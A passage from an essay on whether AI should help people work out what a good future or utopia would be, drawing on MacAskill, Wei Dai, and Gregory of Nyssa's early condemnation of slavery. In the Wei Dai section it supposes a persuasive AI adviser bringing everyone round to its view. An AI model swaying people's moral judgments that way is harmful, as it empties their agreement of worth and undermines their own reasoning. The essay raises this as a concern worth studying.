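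So none of these processes is neutral, but some are much less partisan than others. A debate that lets the losers speak and try again favours patience and free speech, but a monk or a hedonist would have to give up far less under it than in a world built to the other's plan. Popper's concern about complaints is a reasonable test, because if the people running a process hear complaints and can act on them, they have some chance of discovering its bias. The test works badly for those who can't complain, such as a calf or a worker designed to enjoy servitude. The rules would have to name somebody else to speak for them.

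### Should AI help to work it out?

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that, although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. Forethought's *Better Futures* series discusses "deliberative AI" as one possible action. The newsletter reader wondered whether a safe superintelligence would be much better than people at answering such questions.

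In *Should we automate discussion about utopia?*, the blogger croissanthology argues both sides of the question. He thinks people who write about utopia mostly react to one another's visions and seldom seem to change their minds, so having an AI do the thinking may be the only realistic plan. But this feels cowardly to him, because if people want to remain a species that doesn't shrink from challenges, it is odd to begin by handing over the hardest one. He then imagines descendants who find this hesitation foolish, because the machines saved the world and nobody missed the dignity of doing it unaided.

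Whether the worry about courage is justified depends on how people use AI. Chess players get better by practising against a computer, but not by copying its moves. Someone could similarly ask an AI to find the weakest step in her argument, or to describe how a hunter-gatherer or a nun might see her utopia, and still have to make up her own mind.

Wei Dai, commenting on MacAskill's essay, had a deeper doubt about whether people can reflect well on their values. He thinks most lack both the raw ability and the philosophical tradition to do so, and people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. They also adopt moral views partly to gain status, which few will admit. He expects AI to make all this worse, or at least not improve it enough, unless someone finds the right way to think about such questions and can convince everyone else that it is right. Otherwise, people would have no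 reliable way to check an AI's answer. A persuasive enough AI adviser could get everyone to agree with it, but their agreement would be worth little, for the same reason that the approval of Huxley's conditioned citizens is.

However, checking a moral idea may sometimes be easier than discovering it. In 379 the bishop Gregory of Nyssa condemned slavery altogether, which Nielsen (2026), in *The Unimagined Good*, calls the first clear condemnation on record. Gregory argued that humans are made in God's image and that God himself would not enslave them, so nobody else has the authority to. Any Christian could follow the argument, although almost nobody had thought of it. Nielsen argues that Gregory added a new view rather than picking the best of those available in his time, as people did more recently when they began giving kidneys to strangers. Joyce Roush, an American nurse, did so in 1999,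 which surprised a surgeon who had met many donors, because all the others had been helping a friend or relative.

Nielsen compares people with sharks, wasps and elephants, and says that only humans have this kind of moral imagination. If machines lack it too, an AI could help people choose among existing ideas of utopia but could not add new ones. Researchers could test this by training a model only on texts written before some great moral change and checking whether it ever produces arguments for the change. If Gregory had consulted a model trained only on surviving ancient texts, he might well have read that every civilisation kept slaves and that no respected author objected.

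Gregory's idea also had little effect for more than a thousand years. Augustine, who was far more influential, still treated slavery as a consequence of sin and part of the divine order. An adviser that presented Gregory's argument to Augustine and showed him which of his replies failed would have been useful, even if it could never have thought of the argument.
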